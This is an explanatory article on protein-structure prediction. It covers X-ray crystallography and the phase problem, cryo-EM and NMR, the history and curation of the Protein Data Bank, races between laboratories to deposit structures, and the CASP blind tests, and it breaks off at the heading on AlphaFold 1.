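# AlphaFold as a scientific tool: how protein-structure prediction changed biological research

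## Protein structures and how laboratories determine them

AlphaFold is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of the amino acids in its chain. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive to which structural biologists have contributed laboratory results since 1971. They released AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, in 2021, and a year later anyone could look up a predicted shape for more than 200 million proteins. The value of a prediction depends on how much time and money it would take to determine the shape another way.

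### Sequence and structure

Proteins speed up chemical reactions, pass signals and copy genetic information in cells. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Folding and the Thermodynamic Hypothesis, 1950-1962*, all amino acids have a common root, and these roots join to form a repeating backbone. Amino acids differ in the side group that sticks out from the backbone and gives each kind its chemical character. A chain can contain anywhere from a handful of amino acids to several thousand, and their order is the protein's sequence.

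Biologists can usually learn a protein's sequence from its gene, without a sample of the protein. The gene encodes each amino acid as three letters of DNA (ATG, for instance, stands for methionine), so they can translate it with a lookup table. Reading genes has become cheap. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that researchers had essentially the full set of human protein sequences by 2003, and then used faster machines to extend the work to bacteria, viruses and other species.

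A protein's sequence, though, gives little idea of what the protein does. The chain folds, and the resulting structure determines what the protein can grip, cut or carry. HIV, for example, makes several of its proteins as one long chain, which an enzyme called HIV-1 protease cuts into separate proteins. Without these cuts, the virus never matures into its infectious form. RCSB PDB's *HIV-1 Protease* describes the enzyme as two identical chains of 99 amino acids that together form a tunnel covered by two flexible flaps. The flaps open, close around the long viral chain and hold it in the tunnel, where two amino acids at the centre use a water molecule to break it.

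The drug saquinavir lies in the same tunnel much as a protein chain would, but the enzyme cannot cut it, so it stays lodged there and the virus cannot mature. Laboratories reported the first structures of the protease in 1989, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved saquinavir, the first drug of its class, in 1995. Hill and Stein use the case to illustrate structure-based drug design, in which chemists shape a molecule to fit a binding site they can see. This slightly oversimplifies saquinavir's development, in which the structure was a valuable input but one of several. Patrick (2023), in *Molecular Modelling Exercises*, notes that the developers started from a peptide, a short protein-like chain, and modified it to make it less peptide-like and easier for the body to absorb. Biologists had already shown that viruses with a disabled protease were not infectious, which is why researchers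 wanted the structure.

### X-ray crystallography and the missing phases

Most of the structures in the PDB come from X-ray crystallography. A team copies the protein's gene, gets a host organism to produce the protein, purifies it and tries to grow a crystal. A crystal is necessary because a single molecule scatters X-rays too weakly to measure, whereas billions of copies in an ordered array scatter them together. Proteins do not naturally form such arrays, and *Protein Crystallography in Vaccine Research and Development* describes crystallisation as often the step that limits the pace of the method. The method works best on rigid proteins. Flexible ones may never form good crystals, and even in a good crystal the parts that move can blur until they disappear from the result.

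Next the team puts the crystal in an X-ray beam. The crystal scatters the beam into a pattern of spots, and a detector records how bright each spot is. What the crystallographer wants from the pattern is a map of electron density, because atoms sit where the electrons are concentrated. Each spot corresponds to a wave, and the map is the sum of all the waves:

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F(hkl)| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − α(hkl)]

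Here ρ is the density at a point, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and h, k and l are the whole numbers that label a spot. |F| is the amplitude, or strength, of the wave, and α is its phase, which describes where its crests fall relative to those of the other waves. The amplitude is proportional to the square root of the spot's brightness, so it can be calculated from what the detector records. The detector does not record the phase, and crystallographers call this the phase problem. A light microscope avoids the problem because its lens recombines the scattered waves directly. *Facing the phase problem* (Hendrickson, 2023) explains that there are no lenses for X-rays of this kind.

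Losing the phases is a serious problem because an image depends more on its phases than on its amplitudes. *Introduction to phasing* (Taylor, 2010) reproduces a demonstration by the crystallographer Kevin Cowtan, in which combining the amplitudes from a picture of a duck with the phases from a picture of a cat produces a picture of a cat.

Amplitudes and phases are related only through the structure itself, so every method of recovering the phases relies on some prior knowledge of the structure. In the 1950s Max Perutz and John Kendrew soaked protein crystals in solutions of heavy atoms. By the formula Taylor gives, one mercury atom in a protein of 1,000 atoms changes the brightness of the spots by about 25% on average. A crystallographer can use those changes to locate the mercury, then use its position as a reference for finding the phases. But one such crystal leaves two possible phases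 for each spot, and the crystallographer generally needs another, with heavy atoms in different places, to choose between them. The soaking must also leave the crystal otherwise unchanged, because in a typical case a change of half a percent in the dimensions of the repeating unit would alter the brightness by 15%, enough to obscure much of the signal.

Molecular replacement is much easier, but it requires a similar protein whose structure has already been solved. It works because homologs, proteins related by evolution, usually have similar structures. Michael Rossmann and David Blow described the approach in 1962. A program uses the solved homolog in place of the new protein and searches for the position in the crystal that best accounts for the measured pattern. The position is defined by three angles and three distances, and most modern programs search for the angles and distances separately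 to save time, according to *Recent developments in MrBUMP*. The program then calculates the phases the homolog would produce in that position and combines them with the amplitudes from the real crystal to make a first map of the new protein.

Taylor's rule of thumb is that the two sequences should be more than 25% identical and that the backbones should typically lie within 2 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). As the PDB grew, more and more proteins met these conditions. Bunkóczi, Echols and colleagues (2013) report in *Phaser.MRage* that laboratories used the method for nearly 80% of the structures they deposited in 2012.

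As the duck and the cat show, phases from a wrong model pull the map towards that model, because phases carry most of the picture. *Protein X-ray Crystallography and Drug Discovery* points out that heavy-atom methods avoid this bias but require additional and sometimes tedious experiments. For a protein with no solved homolog, molecular replacement had no starting model until laboratories began to use predicted structures as stand-ins.

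Even when the phases are known, the first map is rarely clear enough to interpret. Programs improve it by setting the watery regions between the molecules to the density expected of water, recalculating the phases and repeating. The crystallographer, or another program, then traces the chain through the map and adjusts the atoms' positions until the model agrees with the data. The measurements are usually not sufficient for this on their own. According to RCSB PDB's *Guide to Understanding PDB Data*, scientists add what they already know, such as the sequence and the normal lengths and angles of chemical bonds. An experimental structure is therefore also a model that relies partly on background knowledge, but unlike a predicted structure, it is based on measurements of that particular protein.

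### Cryo-electron microscopy and NMR

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) does not require crystals. Researchers freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice and image them with a beam of electrons. Each image is a flat projection of one molecule at an unknown angle, and software combines the images into a three-dimensional map, roughly as a hospital CT scanner does. One map of the enzyme beta-galactosidase used more than 90,000 images. The method suits large complexes and proteins in cell membranes, many of which crystallise badly, but the microscopes cost millions of dollars. Better detectors and software have brought the level of detail in cryo-EM maps close to that of crystallography.

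Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution. The researcher puts the sample in a strong magnetic field and probes it with radio waves, and the response shows which atomic nuclei are close together. Software then searches for structures that fit all these distances. It normally finds several, which agree closely in some regions and differ in others, presumably where the protein is flexible. NMR is the best method for proteins that move, but the signals from a large protein overlap too much to separate.

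### What a structure costs, and how many are missing

Hill and Stein estimate that determining one structure takes months to years and costs around $100,000 or more. Mohnen and Gans (2026) give a range of $100,000 to $300,000 in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. Even with industrial-scale, optimised production lines, the Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2017, deposited structures in the PDB for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected, at $66,000 to $138,000 per structure.

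Five decades of work have produced structures for about 130,000 distinct proteins. Public databases hold sequences for hundreds of millions, so fewer than 0.1% have an experimental structure. That share slightly understates what biologists knew, because they could already build a usable model of a protein at almost no cost if aidentified close relative had a known structure. But there were large gaps even for human proteins, which attracted the most interest. Before AlphaFold 2, Mohnen and Gans report, experiments had resolved only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and about a quarter of human proteins had no structural data at all. The sample was also not random, because laboratories chose proteins that mattered to medicine or to a biological puzzle, and among those they favoured the ones that were easier to work with.

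### The prediction problem

The hope of closing the gap by calculation rests on an experiment by Christian Anfinsen and colleagues on ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids from the cow's pancreas. Eight of its amino acids carry sulphur groups that pair up to form four bonds. They can pair in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, only one of which is right. The team unfolded the protein and let the bonds form while a high concentration of urea kept the chain from folding. This produced a scrambled mixture with about 1% of the normal activity. They then removed the urea and added a small amount of a chemical that lets the sulphur groups swap partners. Within hours, the mixture turned into a product they could not distinguish from natural ribonuclease.

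Only the chain itself could have guided its folding in the test tube. In his Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains*, Anfinsen (1972) drew the general conclusion that a protein in its normal surroundings takes the structure in which the free energy of the whole system is lowest. He called this the thermodynamic hypothesis. If it is correct, the sequence determines the structure in those surroundings, and it should be possible to compute the structure from the sequence.

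A protein's sequence may carry the information for its shape, but the protein may still need the right conditions to fold correctly. Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2026), in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, note that a large fraction of proteins cannot refold in a test tube after being unfolded, and clump together instead. In the bacterium *E. coli*, an estimated third of proteins fold at least partly while the cell is still building the chain.

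In a talk titled *How to Fold Graciously*, Levinthal (1969) showed why nobody could compute a protein's structure by trying every possibility. He considered a protein of 150 amino acids, whose shape depends on some 450 angles, 300 of them rotations along the chain. Ten settings for each rotation would already give 10^300 configurations, the number he arrived at. Real proteins fold in seconds, and he estimated that a chain could try at most about 10^8 shapes in that time. Karplus (1997) used a much smaller number, 10^70 configurations, and calculated that trying them all at 10^-11 seconds each would still take 10^59 seconds, or about 10^52 years.

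Levinthal had an answer to this problem, which people often call a paradox. He thought that short stretches of the chain form stable contacts early and that these contacts guide the rest of the folding, so the protein never searches at random. He also doubted Anfinsen's hypothesis, arguing that the final shape need not have the lowest possible energy, only an energy low enough to keep the protein in that shape. If so, the route a chain takes as it folds could affect its final shape.

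"The protein folding problem" therefore refers to two problems: predicting the final shape from the sequence, and explaining how the chain reaches it. A program that learns from solved examples can make progress on prediction without resolving the differences between Anfinsen's and Levinthal's accounts of folding, because it needs only a reliable link between sequences and final shapes.

AlphaFold 2 seems to be a program of this sort. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the series of intermediate shapes that eight prediction programs generate on the way to an answer with laboratory measurements on 170 proteins. One test was to say whether a protein folds in a single step or passes through intermediates. AlphaFold 2 got about 61% right, where guessing would get 50% and a simple rule that used only the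 chain's length got about 66%. The comparison is rough, because the team had only one series per protein from AlphaFold 2, and its intermediate shapes are steps in a computation that was not designed to imitate nature. Still, the result counts against the idea that the program predicts well because it has captured how proteins fold. Wells and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 also did poorly on the shapes of half-built chains, though their search found only six studies with structures of folding intermediates to test it on, each covering a single protein. The PDB consists almost entirely of finished shapes, so a system that learned from it had little chance to learn how proteins reach them.

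### Research, credited contribution or infrastructure

It is not obvious what to call a system that predicts the shape of a protein nobody has examined but does not explain how the protein folds. Three descriptions are worth testing, and each requires different evidence.

If AlphaFold does scientific research, then a predicted structure must count as a finding. It must answer an open question about a particular protein, on grounds that other scientists can check, and they must be able to rely on it without first doing the experiment themselves. High average accuracy is not enough, because a biologist needs to know whether the prediction for this protein is accurate. Someone who thinks research should also explain things will not be satisfied by the results on folding pathways.

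Crediting AlphaFold with a contribution requires a result that would not have existed without it, or would have come much later, and a defensible way to divide the credit. Dividing the credit is awkward because engineers at Google DeepMind built the system, but it was trained on structures that other people had spent years determining, and its users still have to choose the question and interpret the answer.

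Infrastructure is a shared resource that many researchers rely on and somebody must maintain. For AlphaFold to qualify, scientists would have to use it routinely in their own research, on dependable terms, and their work would have to suffer if it disappeared. Somebody would also have to pay for its upkeep, but AlphaFold would not need to have discovered anything.

The same work can be research, earn credit for its makers, and serve as infrastructure. The 1989 structures of HIV-1 protease were research findings, and the laboratories that solved them got the credit. The structures then became part of an archive that drug designers routinely consult. So neither AlphaFold's value as infrastructure nor a prize for its makers settles whether it is research.

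## 1971 to 2020: a shared archive of structures

Around 1970, crystallographers shared a solved structure by sending each other punched cards, one for each atom. Even a small protein such as myoglobin took more than 1,000 cards, and only a few laboratories exchanged them. Berman (2008), in *The Protein Data Bank*, recalls that a group of young crystallographers, including Berman, Edgar Meyer and Gerson Cohen, began discussing a central archive at a meeting in Ottawa in 1970. The next year, many of the world's protein crystallographers met at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, where Max Perutz called an informal session on how to collect and distribute coordinates, the x, y and z positions of the atoms. Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, volunteered to host an American archive. He arranged to run it jointly with Olga Kennard, who had founded a similar archive for crystal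 structures in Cambridge, England. They announced the Protein Data Bank (PDB) that October, and it began with seven structures, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*.

Growth was slow at first. Hamilton died in 1973, and his colleague Tom Koetzle kept the project going. In January 1976 the archive held 23 structures and had a grant of $33,000 from the National Science Foundation. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, count 957 structures in 1992, 10,000 in 1999, 100,000 in 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025. Better technology explains much of this growth. Gene cloning let laboratories make proteins in quantity, and particle accelerators called synchrotrons supplied far more intense X-rays. But the archive could grow only if the people who solved structures deposited them, and many were reluctant.

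### From voluntary to compulsory deposition

A structure took years of work, and competitors could easily build on it once they had the coordinates. The historian Bruno Strasser describes the consequences in his 2019 history of biological collections, *Collecting Experiments: Making Big Data Biology*. According to Helliwell's (2022) review of the book, the PDB held 145 structures in 1980 and lacked another 60 that had already appeared in print. For three-quarters of the 145, it also lacked the processed diffraction data, so nobody else could check the model against the measurements. The archive's staff wrote to authors and telephoned them. They even tried prize draws, as Hill and Stein (2025) mention in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, citing Strasser.

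In the 1980s the crystallographer Fred Richards organised a petition to make deposition a condition of publication. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) issued guidelines under which authors were to deposit their coordinates when they published. They could keep the coordinates hidden for up to a year and the amplitudes of the diffracted waves for up to four years. Most major journals adopted these terms, and the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), made its funding conditional on sharing.

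According to Helliwell's summary of Strasser, journals required proof of deposition by 1990, but enforcement seems to have been uneven. *Making coordinates available*, an IUCr newsletter item, reports that *Cell*, *Nature* and two other journals published papers without coordinates, and that letters to the editors of *Cell* and *Nature* went unanswered.

The next dispute was over the year's delay, known as the hold. In *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data*, Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues (1998) noted that the PDB was receiving a new structure every five hours on average, and that depositors were withholding nearly half of these structures. The hold had made sense when a structure took years to solve, but by then a laboratory could often solve one in less than a year. Bloom and colleagues also pointed out that no single group could pursue every use of a structure, and that researchers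 who sequenced genes had never withheld their data for long.

The IUCr's officers replied in *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data* (1999) that the community was still evenly split, and that 33% of respondents in a journal's poll had opposed ending the hold on coordinates. The officers worried mainly that companies unable to delay release might stop publishing structures, or publish them only in journals that did not require deposition. They thought an archive with some entries temporarily hidden was arguably more valuable to science than an incomplete one. They proposed a maximum delay of six months for coordinates and a year for amplitudes.

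In July 1998 the PDB let depositors choose to release their structures on the day of publication. Sussman (1998), in *Protein Data Bank Deposits*, reported that depositors were already requesting a hold on fewer than 22% of the 813 entries submitted through the new software. In January 1999 the NIH (1999) stopped allowing researchers it funded to delay the release of coordinates. Its notice listed structure prediction among the kinds of research that needed prompt access to structures.

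The archive quadrupled over the next eight years, so open release clearly did not cut off deposits, though nobody can count the structures that companies kept to themselves. The PDB made the measurements compulsory later than the coordinates, requiring amplitudes for crystal structures since 2008 and density maps for cryo-EM structures since 2016.

### One deposition, from upload to release

Brookhaven ran the American archive until 1998, when a consortium led by Rutgers University and two partners won the contract. In 2003 this consortium, RCSB PDB, joined centres in Britain and Japan to form the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), which manages a single archive under common rules. Each centre handles depositions from its part of the world.

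Suppose a laboratory in Brazil has solved a crystal structure. It uploads the coordinates, the amplitudes, the protein's sequence and a description of the experiment to the American centre through OneDep, a system that all the centres share. Software then compares the model with the data and with what chemists know about proteins, and produces a validation report. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, explain three of the measures in it:

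- Resolution is the smallest spacing between planes of atoms that the diffraction pattern reveals. Below 1.5 ångströms individual atoms are distinct. Above 4 ångströms the coordinates of a single atom mean nothing.
- R-free tests the model on data that played no part in building it. The crystallographer sets aside about 10% of the measurements, fits the model to the rest, and then calculates how badly the model disagrees with the part set aside. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63. At a resolution of d ångströms, where d is 2 or less, a good model should score no more than d/10 + 0.05, which gives 0.25 at 2 ångströms.
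- Ramachandran outliers are amino acids whose backbone angles are unusual for a protein. A few are real features, but most are mistakes in the model.

A curator at the centre checks the sequence against sequence databases, gives the atoms of any ligand (a molecule bound to the protein) their standard names, and adds notes, for instance on mutations that cause disease. The laboratory reviews the result. The entry then stays hidden, usually for two to six months, while a journal considers the paper. According to the wwPDB, the archive releases the entry when the paper appears, when the authors ask, or after a hold of at most a year if no paper has appeared. Anyone can then download it free and use it for any purpose.

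Archiving a structure costs far less than determining it by experiment. Berman and Burley estimate that in 2023 RCSB PDB spent about $420 to process each new structure and $10 a year to keep it. They estimate that replacing the 214,070 structures then in the archive would cost about $21 billion.

The PDB's 1976 file format used 80-column lines, copied from punched cards. This limited the number of atoms in a file, so curators had to split large complexes across several files. In the 1990s an IUCr working group designed a replacement without this limit, now called PDBx/mmCIF. Its dictionary contains well over 3,000 definitions and specifies how the items relate, so a program can read an entry without relying on unwritten conventions. PDBx/mmCIF became the archive's master format in 2014. That year the PDB also ran its validation software on every crystal structure already in the archive, including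 those from the 1970s.

Anyone training a program to predict structures therefore had well over 100,000 examples in one format. Each paired a structure with a sequence that a curator had checked, and quality measures made it easy to exclude poor structures. Almost all the structures had also been determined by experiment. Since October 2006 the wwPDB has accepted only coordinates that rest substantially on experiment, which kept the output of earlier prediction programs out of later depositions. No one had to negotiate a licence to use the data. Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier (2025), in *And the winner is…Alphafold!*, observe that the archive's openness made it available to whoever had the computing power, in this case a subsidiary of Google.

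Berman and Burley go further and argue that this kind of protein-structure prediction would not exist without an open, validated and expertly curated archive. Both work for the PDB, so they are hardly neutral, but their central point seems right because no other collection of experimental structures came close in size. It is harder to say how much the curation contributed, as opposed to the number of structures.

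Curators have rarely received much credit for this kind of work. Strasser documents this at the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*, a collection of sequences that Margaret Dayhoff began publishing in 1965. Helliwell reports that scientists often disparaged the job as clerical, and US funding agencies were reluctant to pay for it.

### Which proteins laboratories studied

Curators could check a structure, but they had no say in which proteins laboratories submitted. Besides medical interest and ease of handling, Mohnen and Gans name similarity to an already solved protein as an influence on what laboratories chose. Molecular replacement makes the relatives of a solved protein easier to solve, so the archive tends to add proteins related to those it already contains.

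As a result, the archive contains many repeats. The PDB now holds more than 700 structures of HIV-1 protease, many with different drug candidates in the enzyme's tunnel. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein count about 30,000 groups of proteins with sequences at least 50% alike, with an average of six depositions per group. The repeats are often useful because they show chemists how each new compound binds, but they do not extend coverage to new kinds of protein.

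Proteins that sit in cell membranes make up nearly a quarter of all proteins and an even larger share of drug targets, yet Hill and Stein found that they accounted for just 1.5% of PDB structures. Membrane proteins do not dissolve in water, which makes them very difficult to purify and crystallise. Laboratories also avoided very large proteins and those with long floppy stretches. Proteins found in only a few species often had no related protein with a solved structure to start from.

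The US government launched the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) in 2000 to fill gaps in the archive deliberately. Proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence nearly always fold the same way, so the plan was to determine one structure per family experimentally and use computers to model the other members. Most laboratories chose proteins to answer a biological question. The PSI's centres instead looked mainly for families with no known structure, as Marsden, Lewis and Orengo (2007) explain in *Towards a comprehensive structural coverage of completed genomes*.

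The Protein Structure Initiative mainly developed automated methods in its first phase, to 2005, and used them at scale in its second. Norvell's *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* describes a ten-year, $600 million programme that had spent $270 million on its first 1,200 structures. That average of $225,000 per structure includes the cost of developing the methods, and is well above the cost on the optimised production lines. Even on those lines, only a few per cent of the chosen proteins yielded a structure. The host organism might not produce the protein, or the protein might not survive purification or might never crystallise.

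Whether the PSI was worthwhile depends on what one wanted from it. Berman reports that by 2007 structural-genomics centres worldwide, including the PSI's, had deposited more than 5,500 structures, about half of them novel. *The evolution of structural genomics* credits Japan's Protein 3000 project with structures for 1,192 unique protein families, compared with 597 for the PSI. Many of the proteins in the Japanese project had no known function, and critics in Japan also objected to the expense. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* reports a similar complaint that many PSI structures had little relevance to biology. Steven Almo, who led one of the PSI's centres, told the magazine that the whole field had benefited from the programme's robotic crystallisation and automated screening.

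The PSI also corrected the bias towards convenient proteins less than its aims might suggest. RCSB PDB (2017) lists 116 membrane-protein structures from the programme's last phase, compared with 1,021 structures of proteins that have a single domain (a compact folding unit).

Biologists had little use for the structure of a protein nobody was studying. But a structure from an unfamiliar family may well be more useful than another HIV-1 protease to a program that has to learn how sequences in general relate to structures. In Mohnen and Gans's economic model, a laboratory gets no reward for what such a structure contributes to later prediction systems. A laboratory's usual reward was a paper, preferably the first on its protein.

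### Races between laboratories

In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein used the archive's deposition and release dates to measure the benefit of being first. The PDB hides an entry between deposition and release, so two teams can deposit the same protein without knowing about each other. The team whose entry is released first wins the race. The study found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

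One was over an enzyme called cytochrome P450cam, bound to its partner protein. A team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in *Science*, and Leiden in the more specialised *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39. The Leiden team wrote that the two structures showed the partner protein in essentially the same position. Such agreement helps anyone who wants to learn from the archive, because it suggests that independent laboratories reach the same answer.

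On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, which left it with 44% of the pair's combined total. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the difference shrank to 4%, which suggests that editors and referees care more about priority than readers do. Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory took 65% of the citations when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure laboratory took only 46% when it beat a well-known one.

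These figures measure the effect of losing a race only if the winners were not simply better scientists. Hill and Stein could not assign winners at random, but they found that a team's record and institution did little to predict who would win. They also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who overestimated both the risk of losing and the harm it would do. The respondents put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and expected to lose 59% of their citations if it happened.

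Researchers who overestimate the danger of being scooped are likely to hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein looked at 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind, and used facts available beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how many citations each would attract. They compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th). The promising proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race. Laboratories finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index that combines resolution, R-free and Ramachandran outliers.

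Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could also explain why their structures were of lower quality. Adjusting for protein size made little difference, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Structural-genomics centres such as the PSI's offer a better check, because their scientists had much less reason to race. NIGMS's *Policy on Release of Structures* required PSI centres to deposit each structure within four weeks of completing it, with no hold, and only about 20% of structural-genomics structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the rest. Quality fell less steeply with importance at these centres than elsewhere, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. This assumes that importance and difficulty go together to the same degree in both groups, which is plausible but hard to prove. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment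 that varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed, and researchers said they would work faster and run fewer checks when they expected more competition.

The damage to the archive was mostly temporary, because other laboratories later deposited better structures of the same proteins. The early haste probably mattered little for a program trained decades after the PDB's founding. But it was expensive, because improving a structure nearly always means repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per repeat, laboratories have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that their competitors had rushed.

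## 1994 to 2018: blind tests of structure prediction

Developers of prediction programs could learn from the many structures in the PDB, but they could not test their programs well on them, because every answer was public. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, yet their methods did badly on practical problems. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suggest that some of the successes were "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure. This could have happened without cheating, since a researcher who adjusts a program until it works on a handful of known proteins can easily end up with one that works only on those.

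In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and three colleagues organised a test of structure prediction in which the predictors could not know the answers. It became CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and has run every two years since. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they expect to solve soon, or have solved but not released. The organisers publish only the sequences, each with a deadline, and prediction groups submit their models. Independent assessors, who know the groups only by number, then compare the models with the experimental structures, and the participants meet to discuss the results.

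Finding proteins for the first round was hard. *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) reports that mass emails and appeals at scientific meetings brought in 33. Laboratories did not solve some of the structures in time and released others too early, which left 24 proteins with at least one prediction. Thirty-five teams took part. The organisers had tried to recruit the best-known people in the field, but of the four they considered essential to the hardest category, two declined and two agreed but never submitted predictions.

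The organisers wrote that "plenty went wrong with these predictions", and they thought these failures were the main value of the exercise. They asked the teams that published their results to explain what had failed and why. CASP grew quickly, and by 2016 nearly 100 groups were submitting more than 50,000 models for 82 targets, according to CASP's *13th Community Wide Experiment*.

### Scoring a model

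Since the third round, in 1998, assessors have had a common score called GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. It then takes the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four figures:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

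If a model has 60% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75.

An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares each error before averaging, so a few large errors can dominate the result. Suppose a model places 90 of a protein's 100 amino acids exactly right, but the tail of ten is 30 ångströms out of place. When the 90 are aligned with the true structure, the deviation is about 9.5 ångströms, the same as for a model in which every amino acid is 9.5 ångströms off. The first model scores 90 on GDT_TS and the second scores 0.

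As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues treat a model scoring around 20 as largely random and one scoring around 50 as having the right overall fold. A model scoring around 70 is also accurate locally, and one scoring above 95 is as good as a model built from experimental data.

### Methods before deep learning

The most direct approach was to simulate the physics. A program calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes around 10^12 steps. Even then, small errors in the forces can lead to the wrong shape. In 1994, Moult and colleagues expected so little of such methods that they counted any significant resemblance to the real structure as a success. Simulation and related methods later did well on some small proteins, but they did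 not scale to larger ones.

Modelling on a homolog was far more reliable. The modeller lines up the new sequence with that of a relative whose structure is known, copies the relative's backbone, rebuilds the loops where the two differ and fits the new side chains. Most of the risk is in the alignment, because a slip of one position puts every amino acid in that stretch almost 4 ångströms from where it belongs. Even with a good alignment, early modellers found it hard to produce a model closer to the target structure than the relative they had started from, and refining the model with physical energy calculations seemed to make it worse. A variant called threading tested the sequence against each fold in a library, to find proteins that shared its fold but had no recognisable sequence similarity.

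Fragment assembly, the basis of the Rosetta program from David Baker's laboratory, was the main option for proteins without a usable relative. Rosetta takes short pieces of known structures whose sequences resemble parts of the new protein. It then changes the shape of one short section at a time and keeps changes that improve a score based on statistics from the PDB (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020, *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*). Each run tries many thousands of changes, and the program has to do many runs because any one can get stuck. In 1998 Rosetta predicted a stretch of 99 amino acids in the bacterial protein MarA with a root-mean-square deviation of 6.4 ångströms. The prediction showed roughly how the chain ran but was of little use for designing a drug.

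After the second round, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". The next three rounds brought steady gains, mostly because better search tools could find more distant homologs. Lupas and colleagues interpret the scores as showing that overall progress then largely stopped from 2002 until 2016. For the hardest targets, those with no usable relative in the PDB, predictions were essentially random in 1994. Smith (2020), in *AlphaFold advances protein folding research*, puts the best score in 2016 at around 40, still below the level at which a model usually has the right fold.

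### What paired mutations reveal

The improvement in 2016 came mainly from an old idea about evolution. Here is an invented alignment of the same short stretch of protein from four species, with one letter for each amino acid:

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | K | L | A | V | S | E | T |
| B | G | K | I | A | V | T | E | T |
| C | G | E | L | A | V | T | K | T |
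| D | G | E | I | A | V | S | K | T |

Positions 2 and 7 always change together. K (lysine) carries a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one, so the two positions always have opposite charges. This would make sense if they touch in the folded protein, because a mutation that put two like charges side by side would weaken the protein, and a second mutation that restored the attraction would tend to survive. Positions 3 and 6 also vary, but they occur in every combination, so nothing suggests that they touch. The positions that never change give no information either way.

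Four sequences could easily match by chance, and related species share many mutations because they inherited them, so the method needs a large and varied alignment. Chains of contacts can also produce false predictions. If position 2 touches 7, and 7 touches 20, then 2 and 20 will tend to change together even if they are far apart. Programs that examined one pair at a time could not distinguish these indirect links from real contacts, and for years only about a fifth of the contacts they predicted were right.

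From around 2010, researchers began to fit all the pairs at once, a technique called direct coupling analysis. It gives each possible sequence a probability:

P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) exp[ Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, hᵢ describes the preference for each amino acid at that position alone, and Jᵢⱼ describes the additional preference for each combination of amino acids at positions i and j. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, strong J terms for positions 2 and 7 and for positions 7 and 20 explain why 2 and 20 vary together, so the J term for 2 and 20 can stay near zero. The pairs with large J terms are the likely contacts.

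In 2014, Baker's laboratory used contacts of this kind to predict a structure accurately without a template. Most hard targets that year had too few known relatives for the method to work, but sequence databases were growing fast, and groups began to use neural networks to clean up the contact maps. In *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues examined each group's most confident predictions for the hardest targets, taking one prediction for every five amino acids in the protein. The best group in 2016 got 47% of them right, and the best in 2018 got more than 70%.

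### AlphaFold 1

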